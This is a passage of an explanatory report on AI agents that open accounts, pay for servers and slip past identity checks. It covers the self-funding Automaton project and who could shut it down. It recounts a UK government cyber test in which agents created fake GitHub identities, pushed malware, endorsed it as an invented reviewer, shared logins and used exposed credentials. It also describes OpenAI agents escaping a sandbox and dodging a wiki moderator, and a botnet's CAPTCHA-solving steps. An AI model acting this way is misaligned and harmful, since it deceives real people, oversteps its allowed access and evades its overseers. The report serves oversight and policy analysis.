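Other hosts work the same way. AgentMetal rents Linux servers for USDC without a signup and promises a working login in under 60 seconds. prim.sh says that, unlike other clouds, it does not require an email, password, credit card or KYC check. It treats the payment receipt as proof of who owns a server. Its smallest machine costs $0.007 an hour, or about $5 a month.

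These hosts can drop the identity checks because they collect USDC in advance and no bank can reverse the transfer. AWS supplies computing first and charges a card later, so it needs a customer who exists, can pay and has not stolen the card. If a customer of these hosts sends spam or runs a phishing page, any damage falls on people who took no part in the sale.

Prepayment also limits how much the agent's creator can lose. A prepaid balance would have limited JertLinc's losses, but the host would have known no more than DN42's volunteers did about who was behind the scan.

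### Thousands of agents

Two days after the release, Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were checking GitHub for updates and deciding for themselves whether to install them. TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), adds that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Nancy's *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days.

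Registered agents are not necessarily running. Setup takes a few commands, and one person with a script could create hundreds of wallets in an afternoon. One early user ran the agent on a Mac after reporting that new servers vanished from Conway's dashboard and that its buttons for buying credits failed. Keeping 18,000 agents on even the smallest machine at prim.sh's price would cost about $3,000 a day, excluding model calls.

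Wen's credit card bills suggest real demand, but they don't show whether the agents paid for servers with their own earnings or with their creators' initial deposits. It is also unclear from the summary how much of his spending Wen recovered in USDC.

### Earnings

No one, including Wen, appears to have published the income and costs of an individual Automaton. In the interview, Wen was vague about what worked. He said that agents that had found a profitable method, such as trading on the prediction market Polymarket or selling software, were keeping it secret, as human traders do. He also expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well. Both points are plausible, but he could have released one agent's monthly totals without revealing its method.

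The clearest profits came from speculation around the project rather than from work done by agents. According to Nancy, outsiders launched a token named CONWAY whose market value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. Its promoters claimed that some of the trading fees went to Wen.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a useful threshold. An agent supports itself when its expected income over some period at least covers its costs:

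income ≥ model calls + paid tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent's costs include its failed attempts, which it pays for whether or not a customer does. An agent that earns less than it spends still depends on a sponsor, whatever its wallet contains, and according to the published evidence this is true of every Automaton so far. Qu and colleagues wrote in the March draft of *Self-Sovereign Agent* that agents could cover their costs on a range of test tasks. The April version is less optimistic and cites a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects, though models have improved a great deal since then.

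A few earnings figures come from elsewhere. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that his agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or 10 cents a post. Claude Opus 4.7 made $0 in the test described earlier. On iLands, an unrelated platform whose agents pay for their own activity with credits, an agent called Yun sent emails begging for money to the news site Futurism. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes Yun as saying it had received no orders in 26 days and was still looking for its first $20 from outside the platform.

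Another iLands agent did find a customer. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes paying $5 for an article and $3 for an expanded version. The agent says a day of activity costs it a few hundred to a few thousand credits, at about 1,000 credits to the dollar, so $8 would last roughly three days to four weeks. But Bronsdon bought the piece because an agent had written it about being an agent, and there can't be many customers for that.

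Automaton seems to have lost momentum by late spring. In late May, SourcePulse's *automaton* recorded 4,524 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) but no code changes for a month, and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive". Conway Cloud might have continued operating without changes to the public code. There has been little sign since then of the growth Wen predicted, although x402 and hosts like AgentMetal still exist.

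### The argument over building it

Wen presents the project partly as a safety measure. He expects agents to outnumber people as models get cheaper, and concedes that some will waste their users' money or game online platforms. He argues that if this is going to happen anyway, it's better for it to happen in public, where people can watch how the agents develop.

Automaton is only partly open. Anyone can read the agent's code, but OKX's unsigned post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes Conway's servers as closed source, including those that handle payments and hold the keys to the models. An agent's creator has the right to inspect its records, but the public does not. Wen also says nothing about earnings, the result that would best help outsiders judge the danger.

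Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, replied to Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces part of his post, which mainly objects to a longer "feedback distance" between people and AI. An agent that works for a person gets corrected when its work is bad, but one that only has to pay its bills can keep producing junk as long as somebody pays for it. Buterin thought that this mostly means "slop" today, but that with more powerful AI it means "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome".

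Buterin also rejected the claim that the agents are sovereign, since they depend on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* likewise argues that adding a wallet doesn't decentralize a system whose model runs on one company's machines. This is accurate, but it is in tension with his first objection. Dependence on a few companies also makes the agents fairly easy to stop, so a version that met Buterin's standard of sovereignty would be more dangerous by his own argument.

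COAI Research's *Position* connects Automaton with the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI systems bit by bit without any single disaster. Denis Romanovskiy, an executive at the software company Softswiss, thought in February that models were still too unreliable to run unsupervised.

Wen's defenders mostly defended experimentation in general. Nader Dabit, who used to work with developers at the blockchain company Eigen Labs, said the industry needed more people to build strange things, and that a bad idea would die on its own. That attitude is reasonable for most software but less comforting for software designed to keep itself running. Wei Dai, of the investment firm 1kx, thought it was futile to tell people what not to build and preferred to shape the platforms that such agents use.

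### Who could still stop a Conway agent

Conway has the most control over an agent. It runs the server, issues the API token, keeps the credit balance and passes requests to the models. It could stop an agent in seconds by withdrawing any of these that the agent depends on, and it wouldn't need to know anyone's name to do so. The wallet's secret key is stored on the server, so deleting the server would also leave the agent's USDC on the ledger where nobody could spend it, unless the agent had saved the key elsewhere.

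However, Conway may not want to intervene, and an agent that keeps a backup can take its money to another host. Qu and colleagues treat dependence on one host as the weak point of a self-funding agent, and copying as the way around it. The outcome then depends on whether copies start faster than hosts shut them down, as in the earlier growth calculation.

Conway also has suppliers. Wen wrote that he had bought more "baremetal" servers, meaning whole physical machines, but didn't name the seller. If they are in another company's data centre, its operator knows whom to bill, and the bank behind Wen's card knows who he is. The usual identity check then applies to the person who resells to the agent instead of to the agent itself. A victim who looked up the internet address behind an attack would probably reach the data centre first. The operator could press Conway to act, or it could disconnect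 the machine, which would also cut off every other customer on it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google presumably see Conway as a single customer, though it may be sending requests for thousands of agents. They also see the text of each request, which includes the agent's identity, balance and survival status, so requests from Automatons should be easy to recognise until the agents rewrite that part of their code. A model company could refuse these requests or close Conway's account. The agents would then probably move to another model in Conway's catalogue, which in February included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. OpenRouter and AI/ML API also sell access to models for cryptocurrency. Refusal would do little more than inconvenience the agents unless all the model companies refused.

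Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving the token. A block has a wider effect than a ban by any single host, because the agent can no longer pay in USDC anywhere from that wallet. However, the agent can create a new wallet for free. If it spends its income within hours, there is little to freeze, and it could keep its savings in ether, Ethereum's own currency, which no issuer can block. Circle would also need somebody to report the address, and probably a legal reason to act. *Self-Sovereign Agent* recommends freezing or seizing funds as a remedy, which should work best against an agent saving up for a copy of itself, because it has to hold a larger balance for a while.

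A facilitator can also refuse a wallet, but this is a weak barrier because a host could run its own facilitator. Fireblocks, which sells cryptocurrency software, offers an open-source one.

Domain registrars have less power over the agent. If a registrar suspends a name, the website and email that use it stop working, but the program keeps running and can buy another name for a few dollars. Losing a name would hurt an honest agent with regular customers more than a scammer that changes names every week.

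The person who first funded the wallet is the best lead for an investigator. The early user with the faulty dashboard, for instance, sent USDC directly from Coinbase, which has to identify its customers. The ledger is public, so an investigator could trace the payment back to the exchange and use a court order to get a name. Copies of the agent can be traced the same way, because each parent funds its child's wallet. This is a better record than the disposable email address PyPI had. The trail is harder to follow if the funder bought the tokens for cash or sent them through a service that mixes many people's money.

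Finding the funder might not stop the agent. The funder can easily switch off an agent that runs on their own computer, but one that runs at a host and makes a profit no longer needs the funder to add money. Qu and colleagues expected early developers to prefer wallets they share with their agents, partly because that lets the developer collect the profits. A shared wallet would also let the developer cut off an agent's copies by emptying it, but Automaton gives each copy its own wallet.

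### With an open-weight model

An agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU doesn't depend on a model company that could refuse it service. prim.sh rents a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory for $1.10 an hour, or $26.40 a day, with none of the usual signup checks. At half a byte per parameter, a model of about 40 billion parameters would just fit in that memory. The blogging agent's $200 a week would cover the rent and leave about $2 a day. But this model would be a small fraction of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an agent running it would probably have more trouble earning the $200.

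Several companies host a larger open-weight model and charge by use. Any of them could turn the agent away, but none could stop the others from offering the model.

The host, Circle and the funding trail remain in either case, but the host matters more when an agent runs its own model, because the weights, files and wallet key are then all on the same rented machine. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* describes a group of OpenAI agents that went rogue on the public internet as not "truly sovereign", because their weights sat on OpenAI's computers and somebody could have shut them down. A host renting out a GPU can also shut down an agent, but only the copies on its own machines. To find the others, it could use the public ledger to see which new wallets the agent's wallet had paid into, and warn the hosts that those wallets were paying.

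## The UK test in which agents opened accounts nobody asked for

People who start an Automaton expect it to open accounts and spend money. In late July 2026, however, agents in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened accounts that nobody had asked for while trying to complete a hacking exercise. AISI, which was the agents' principal, learned of the accounts three days after the test began.

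### The exercise

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times between 25 and 28 July to compare a new range with an existing one. Each agent had to break into three connected systems and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

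AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that AI companies use to block help with hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, which completes the breakdown:

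| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five models AISI did not name | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. An agent is probably less likely than that to start doing this by itself, because the runs influenced one another. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left online.

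### Two accounts and one invented reviewer

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words related to the exercise. It found a real open-source project and seems to have mistaken it for part of the test. The agent created a GitHub account and proposed a change to the project with malicious code hidden inside. It then created a second account, posed as another person, and endorsed the change.

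A real user warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent's first account denied it, and its second claimed to have checked the code independently. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated. The project's maintainer refused the change.

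The second account was useful because people on GitHub tend to assume that two accounts belong to two people. The small cost of a phone check would hardly have deterred an agent that needed only two accounts.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six companies and got past four CAPTCHAs. Some of the companies offer DNS, which translates domain names into numerical addresses, and others offer tunnelling, which makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. The agent used a tunnelling service to put an attack server online. The attack failed, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. Four of the Mythos 5 runs also used tunnelling services to put attack tools online.

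AISI and OpenAI don't mention payments in their descriptions of the incident. GitHub accounts are free, and many tunnelling companies have a free plan, so the agents probably never had to pass the card check that cloud providers rely on most. The July test is therefore weak evidence on whether an agent could open an account at AWS.

It is also debatable how clearly the agents exceeded their instructions. AISI treated GPT-5.6 Sol's registrations as unsanctioned because they involved real companies outside the range and weren't needed for the task. A human contractor with the same vague instructions might well have opened a free tunnelling account without hesitation. The invented reviewer is much harder to interpret as innocent.

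### Accounts left for the next agent

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents doing the same exercise could use it, and later added instructions for working together. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that one run produced 145 repositories (project folders) on GitHub and 33 software releases. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* notes that AISI called one public repository a shared "message board", where later agents picked up instructions and files.

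GPT-5.6 Sol was among the agents that benefited, reusing a GitHub token that OpenAI says "another lab's agent" had left in public. OpenAI doesn't name the lab, but Mythos 5 was the only other model that took unsanctioned actions, so the token almost certainly came from one of its runs.

Even a strict signup check happens only once. After one agent has passed it and published the login, every later agent can skip it.

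Sharing also makes the signup record less useful for attribution. Suppose GitHub had asked every new user which AI model, if any, was operating the account, and the Mythos 5 agent had answered honestly. The answer would have been wrong as soon as GPT-5.6 Sol used the token. AISI would still have been the principal, but only because both agents were in the same test, and an agent belonging to a stranger could have found the same login.

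### Who noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff looked through the agent's activity and found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI says it could have caught the behaviour sooner if it had also monitored this exercise as it ran.

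Neither AISI nor OpenAI reports that GitHub, or any of the DNS and tunnelling companies, had noticed an agent was behind the accounts. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its report. The two then worked together to remove what the agent had left behind, to notify the users it had dealt with and, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, to suspend the account. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. Those terms forbid bots from registering accounts, but the ban seems to have had no practical effect until AISI, the agent's principal, reported the activity.

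GitHub might have closed the accounts anyway after the public warning about malware, or its systems may have flagged something that nobody has disclosed. At the smaller companies, a free account that ran one tunnel for a few hours would hardly have stood out.

GitHub's users did better than the signup checks. One user became suspicious of the code, ran it in an isolated environment and warned the others. The maintainer then rejected the change. They didn't need to know whether the author was a person, because they were judging the code. AISI admits that several cases were close and depended on human vigilance. A busier maintainer might have trusted the second account.

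After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. Of the parties involved, only the principal and possibly the AI company could do such a search. GitHub can see what an account did on GitHub, but not the agent's instructions or its other accounts.

### What the agents believed

AISI cautions that the events were few, the conditions were unusual, and it cannot say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise without going outside it. Other agents went outside the exercise even though their instructions were correct.

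Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. These conditions seem to explain the malware, but they explain the accounts less well, because opening a free GitHub account is ordinary and a filter for cyberattacks would probably allow it. An agent on a normal coding task could open one with every filter on.

It is unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. iTnews quotes a Mythos 5 agent reasoning that GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent still concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

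AISI investigated this further in the autumn. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and tested Mythos 5 in it. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

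The people in these replications really were simulated, so the model had reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, and the experiment is weaker evidence about what the agent believed in July. But Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should take such behaviour seriously even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation. The July incident supports their argument, since the same kind of reasoning led an agent to real developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's own assessment in October called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

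For providers, this means a rule telling agents not to register may fail even with a model that generally follows rules, because the model also has to believe the website is real. AISI now plans to set finer limits on its agents' internet access and to monitor tests as they run. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

### Three thousand names on a German wiki

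AISI knew which agents were its own, but the owners of other websites had to work backwards from the traces agents left. This happened with DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that was about 25 years old and nearly abandoned. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* says the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The technology site tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May. Over about six weeks they posted some 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Other counts are lower; Reuters, for example, reported more than 15,000 edits. The agents used the pages to trade test answers and ways around their restrictions.

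The wiki's moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. The agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup pages with names beginning with "ZZZ".

Outsiders worked out who was responsible. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Seetharaman and Satter describe the clues in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The posts appeared faster than people could write them and dealt with the sort of technical questions AI companies use in tests. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested a link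 with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

These clues suggested, but did not prove, that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The Next Web pointed out that anyone can name an account after an AI company and that Azure has many other customers. The logs also recorded visits from people at OpenAI, after which the agents' activity abruptly stopped. That is harder to explain if the agents belonged to somebody else.

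OpenAI at first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. The company said it had regarded the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow its makers' intentions. According to SiliconANGLE, it contrasted this with the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which it had handled as a security incident and disclosed.

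No American law required OpenAI to tell anyone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

### What a website can find out alone

DseWiki's moderator could see each post's text, time, name and network address. A patient person could work out from these that the posts were automated and came from Azure, but not which Azure customer sent them.

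Microsoft could have matched an address to a customer, and OpenAI must be among the customers it knows best. Its identity checks had not failed. The moderator had no access to that information, and a volunteer would probably have needed a lawyer to get it. DN42's members had been in much the same position when JertLinc's agent arrived.

The people running most of the affected sites had less evidence to work with. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further cases that Nightingale and other volunteers found. Agents made nearly 30 edits from May to July on one of these sites, a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up. If the teacher noticed so few edits, they would have looked like ordinary spam.

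A site's records can also implicate the wrong person. The volunteers found that agents had collected other people's API keys (secret strings much like API tokens) from public web pages and used them to query an FBI site for crime statistics. The statistics were public, so the harm was small. But anyone investigating those queries from the site's records would presumably have started with the keys' owners, whose only mistake was leaving a key where others could find it.

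### More than 100 notices

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began a wide review of its agents' past activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

That figure counts notices, and some of the organisations may have suffered no harm, because OpenAI also notifies an organisation when it can't tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists some of the activities involved, including getting past access controls, using exposed credentials and posting "agent spam" that sites may have to clean up. The list has no separate entry for registering accounts, so the total doesn't show how often agents did this in the way GPT-5.6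 Sol did in the AISI test.

The size of OpenAI's review suggests why the affected sites could not have done it themselves, and without it many of them might never have known that an agent had visited. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 GPUs, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and people then examine the evidence. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) says the work could take months.

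The notices can arrive late. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. By then, a smaller site might have deleted its logs and be unable to check what OpenAI said.

This arrangement also relies on a company to investigate itself and report what it finds. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that the law should require companies to make such incidents public. To its credit, OpenAI has notified far more organisations than outsiders had identified. But the wiki's moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages, and the public learned the cause from volunteers. If agents carried an identifier that websites could check, a site owner would at least know whom to contact.

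### Hugging Face and the borrowed logins

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents did not have to sign up for accounts because they found credentials for existing ones. Hugging Face hosts other people's AI models and datasets. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and went looking for answers to their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 10 July an agent gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed online, all with permission to change files, and shared them with the other agents. "We now have existing HF accounts," one agent noted in its reasoning. The agents then used flaws in Hugging Face's software to get much further into its systems.

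Stricter checks on new customers would not have helped, because the agents were using existing customers' accounts. Even if Hugging Face had kept a passport scan for every user, investigators would have traced the credentials to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face would have gained more from finding and cancelling exposed credentials, or from detecting unusual account activity.

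Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. In a statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish. The company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its logs but did not say whose agents they were.

OpenAI had the records that could answer that question but didn't yet know to look. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. An internal alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July, ten days after its agents had obtained the logins, it found that they were responsible.

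## US banks and the problem of telling agents from people and bots

Customers of several large US banks have deliberately given AI agents their logins, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face used logins that their owners had exposed by accident. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major banks had detected third-party AI agents in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents had tried to do things the customers did not appear to have requested.

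Usually the customer had given an assistant their username and password. Most banks require people to log in to their own accounts, so an agent that logs in breaks the bank's rules even with the customer's consent. Some banks had also tracked agents contacting their call centres. Executives worry most about agents with permission to buy things or move money.

In response, Morgan Stanley began blocking third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give anyone their usernames and passwords. Banks are also rewriting their terms of service and drawing up "day after" plans for securing accounts and restoring access if an agent does serious damage.

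Mills relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no count of agents, accounts or losses. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which could be true even if customers' ordinary assistants log in every day. The claim that agents acted independently is the hardest to assess, because a bank sees a request to move money but not the conversation that led to it. Mills's sources say many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. If a customer told an assistant to sort out her bills and it emptied her savings account to pay them, she and the assistant's maker might disagree about whether it had followed instructions.

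The banks already know who these customers are, but they also need to know who is behind each request. It could be the customer, her agent doing what she asked, her agent doing something she didn't ask for, or a thief's agent, and any of them may have the right password.

Mills quotes no agent makers or customers. Meta, which launched an assistant called Muse in September, has responded to a similar concern about passwords. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, quotes its claim that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it uses them from secure storage. That could prevent the agent from leaking a password, but it wouldn't stop a logged-in agent from making a bad transfer. Customers are evidently willing to break their banks' rules to use agents, and several executives told Mills that the industry needs to find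 a middle ground.

The most likely compromise is read-only access, which most banks have authorised or are moving towards. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have it. A read-only agent can still leak a customer's balance, but it can't move her money, so the bank has less need to work out the agent's intent. The bank has to provide a separate way in for read-only agents, because an agent with the customer's password can do everything she can. Customers who want an agent to pay their bills may keep sharing their passwords.

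### How a website decides that a visitor is a bot

Banks and cloud providers generally combine many clues into a risk score for each login or signup. They allow attempts with low scores, ask for more proof when the score is in the middle, and block attempts with the highest scores or send them to a human reviewer.

One clue is the visitor's network address, which can show whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. The site can also check how many other signups have used that address. It can read the browser's version, language, time zone and screen size, and a returning visitor's browser usually has cookies, small files that the site stored there earlier. The site can time how long the visitor takes to complete a form, and record typing rhythm, mouse movements and which pages the visitor reads.

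Other clues are about the customer. A provider can check whether several accounts share a card, phone number or device, and whether earlier charges went through without a dispute.

| Clue | Fraudster's script | Honest customer's agent in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Data-centre address | Data-centre address |
| Device | New browser with no cookies | New browser with no cookies |
| Speed | Form finished in seconds | Form often finished in seconds |
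| Behaviour | Goes straight to the signup button | Goes straight to the signup button |
| Linked accounts | Many accounts with shared details | Usually one account |
| Payment history | None, or disputed charges | Often a card with a good record |

Network, device, speed and behaviour are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent is honest. They can also fail to reveal that an agent is present. An assistant built into the customer's browser uses her home connection and cookies, so it may look almost exactly like her to a bank.

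### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

Treating automation as a sign of abuse made more sense when few honest customers automated their signups. PurpleUrchin, an operation that the security company Sysdig exposed in October 2022, is an example of the abuse providers faced before AI agents. It used free accounts at GitHub, Heroku and other services to mine cryptocurrency, a practice known as freejacking (Morin, 2022, *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*).

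Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later analysed more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's data. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* counts more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku, which runs customers' applications. It attributes them to a group based in South Africa and traces the group's activity to August 2019.

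The group's software opened a GitHub account in four steps:

1. It started a browser and filled in a made-up username, an email address and a password, using simulated keystrokes.
2. GitHub showed a CAPTCHA that asked the user to pick out a spiral galaxy. The software inverted the colours of each picture, measured how unevenly the red was distributed, and chose the picture with the lowest value.
3. GitHub emailed a code, which another script read from a Gmail inbox.
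4. The software created an access token and a project folder, then set up a workflow that ran mining programs. One version of the workflow had 64 jobs.

None of this needed an AI model. At its peak in November 2022, the operation created three to five GitHub accounts a minute, or 4,320 to 7,200 a day if it ran without a break.

The mining was very inefficient, but the group was not paying for the computers. Sysdig estimated, as quoted in *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts*, that each free GitHub account cost the provider $15 a month and that accounts elsewhere cost $7 to $10. At those rates, providers would lose more than $100,000 for each coin of the cryptocurrency Monero the group mined, then worth $146. The group also used paid services and left the bills unpaid, probably after signing up with fake or stolen cards. One of the largest debts Unit 42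 found on a single account was $190, small enough for a provider to overlook.

The accounts had random usernames, but their repeated use of the same tools exposed the operation. Sysdig found more than 130 packaged programs that the group had stored on Docker Hub, a public software library, and Unit 42 could count accounts because the group's files listed them. A provider could have looked for similar repetition in its records, such as a new account every 15 seconds, similar workflows, and mining as each customer's first activity.

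Unit 42 does not say whether GitHub or Heroku noticed any of these signs. The group was active for about three years before Sysdig described it publicly, so detection was far from perfect even when automation was a good clue.

### When honest signups look automated too

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host gets 100,000 signups a day, 1,000 of them abusive. Its detector checks for signs of automation and catches 900 of the abusive ones. To keep the calculation simple, assume it also flags every honest agent and never flags a person.

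If no honest customers use agents to sign up, the host flags 900 accounts and all of them are abusive. If agents open 1% of the 99,000 honest accounts, it flags 990 honest accounts as well, and abusive accounts make up only 900 of 1,890, or 48%. In general:

abusive share of flagged accounts = 900 ÷ (900 + 99,000 × agents' share of honest signups)

The table also shows how many reviewers the host would need if each flagged account took three minutes to check and each reviewer worked eight hours a day.

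| Agents' share of honest signups | Honest accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are abusive | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 6 |
| 1% | 990 | 48% | 12 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 8% | 68 |
| 40% | 39,600 | 2% | 253 |

The detector catches 900 of the 1,000 abusers in every row. But at 40%, a host that blocks every flagged account turns away 44 honest customers for each abuser, and a host that reviews them all needs 253 people to find the same 900 abusers.

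Real detectors flag some people by mistake and miss some agents, so the decline would be less regular. Abusers can also use AI agents, which can vary their names, pace and behaviour more convincingly than PurpleUrchin's scripts did, so the detector might catch fewer than 900. Providers have not published agents' share of signups, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality.

Evidence unrelated to automation can recover much of the lost accuracy. At the 40% level, the host could apply a second test to the 40,500 flagged accounts, such as a check of the card's history. If that test picked out 80% of the abusers and 5% of the honest agents, it would leave 720 abusive accounts and 1,980 honest ones, so 27% would be abusive. A third test that was equally good and completely independent would leave 576 abusive accounts and 99 honest ones, so 85% would be abusive.

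The host would then act on 576 abusers instead of 900. The tests also wouldn't be fully independent in practice, because a student with her first bank card and no customer history might fail both.

### Other ways to limit abuse

The host could wait to see what an account does. PurpleUrchin's accounts would have been easier to recognise by their mining than by their signup forms, and mining looks much the same whether a person, a script or an agent starts it. But by then the host has already supplied some computing, and the account may have harmed someone. Watching customers' work closely is also intrusive, and some legitimate jobs, such as processing video, keep a machine as busy as mining does.

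Looking for links between accounts works best against operations on PurpleUrchin's scale. It does little against an agent that needs only one account at each company, like GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK test. A crude system could also mistake 10,000 people who use the same coding agent for one fraud ring, because their signups may come from the same data centre through identical browsers. Shared cards, phone numbers and funding wallets are better evidence, though families and small firms share these too.

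Graduated limits reduce how much the host loses to abusers it fails to spot. If each of the 1,000 abusive accounts can use $25 of computing before making its first payment, the host could lose $25,000 a day. A $5 limit would reduce that to $5,000. Honest customers with urgent work would have to wait or ask for a higher limit, and a patient attacker could open accounts months before using them. Like Stripe's monthly limit, a graduated limit does little against many small frauds, so the host would also need to link the accounts.

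With a refundable deposit, abusers risk losing money on every account they open. Suppose a free trial is worth $8 to an abuser, and the host requires a $20 deposit, which it keeps if it catches the abuse. If it catches half of abusers, an abuser loses $10 on average per attempt to gain $8. A trial worth $25 would still be profitable to abuse. The deposit would also tie up almost $2 million from each day's 99,000 honest customers and put off people who only wanted to try the service. A thief could pay it with a stolen card, in which case the host might have to return the money to the card's owner. A stablecoin deposit avoids that problem, but the host learns nothing about who paid it.

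A host could probably protect itself best by setting small initial limits, checking for linked accounts, and requiring deposits only from customers who want a lot of computing immediately. It wouldn't need to decide whether an agent had filled in the sign-up form. Banks can rely less on this approach, because one transfer from a long-standing customer's account can be worth more than thousands of free trials.

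### Amazon's case against Perplexity

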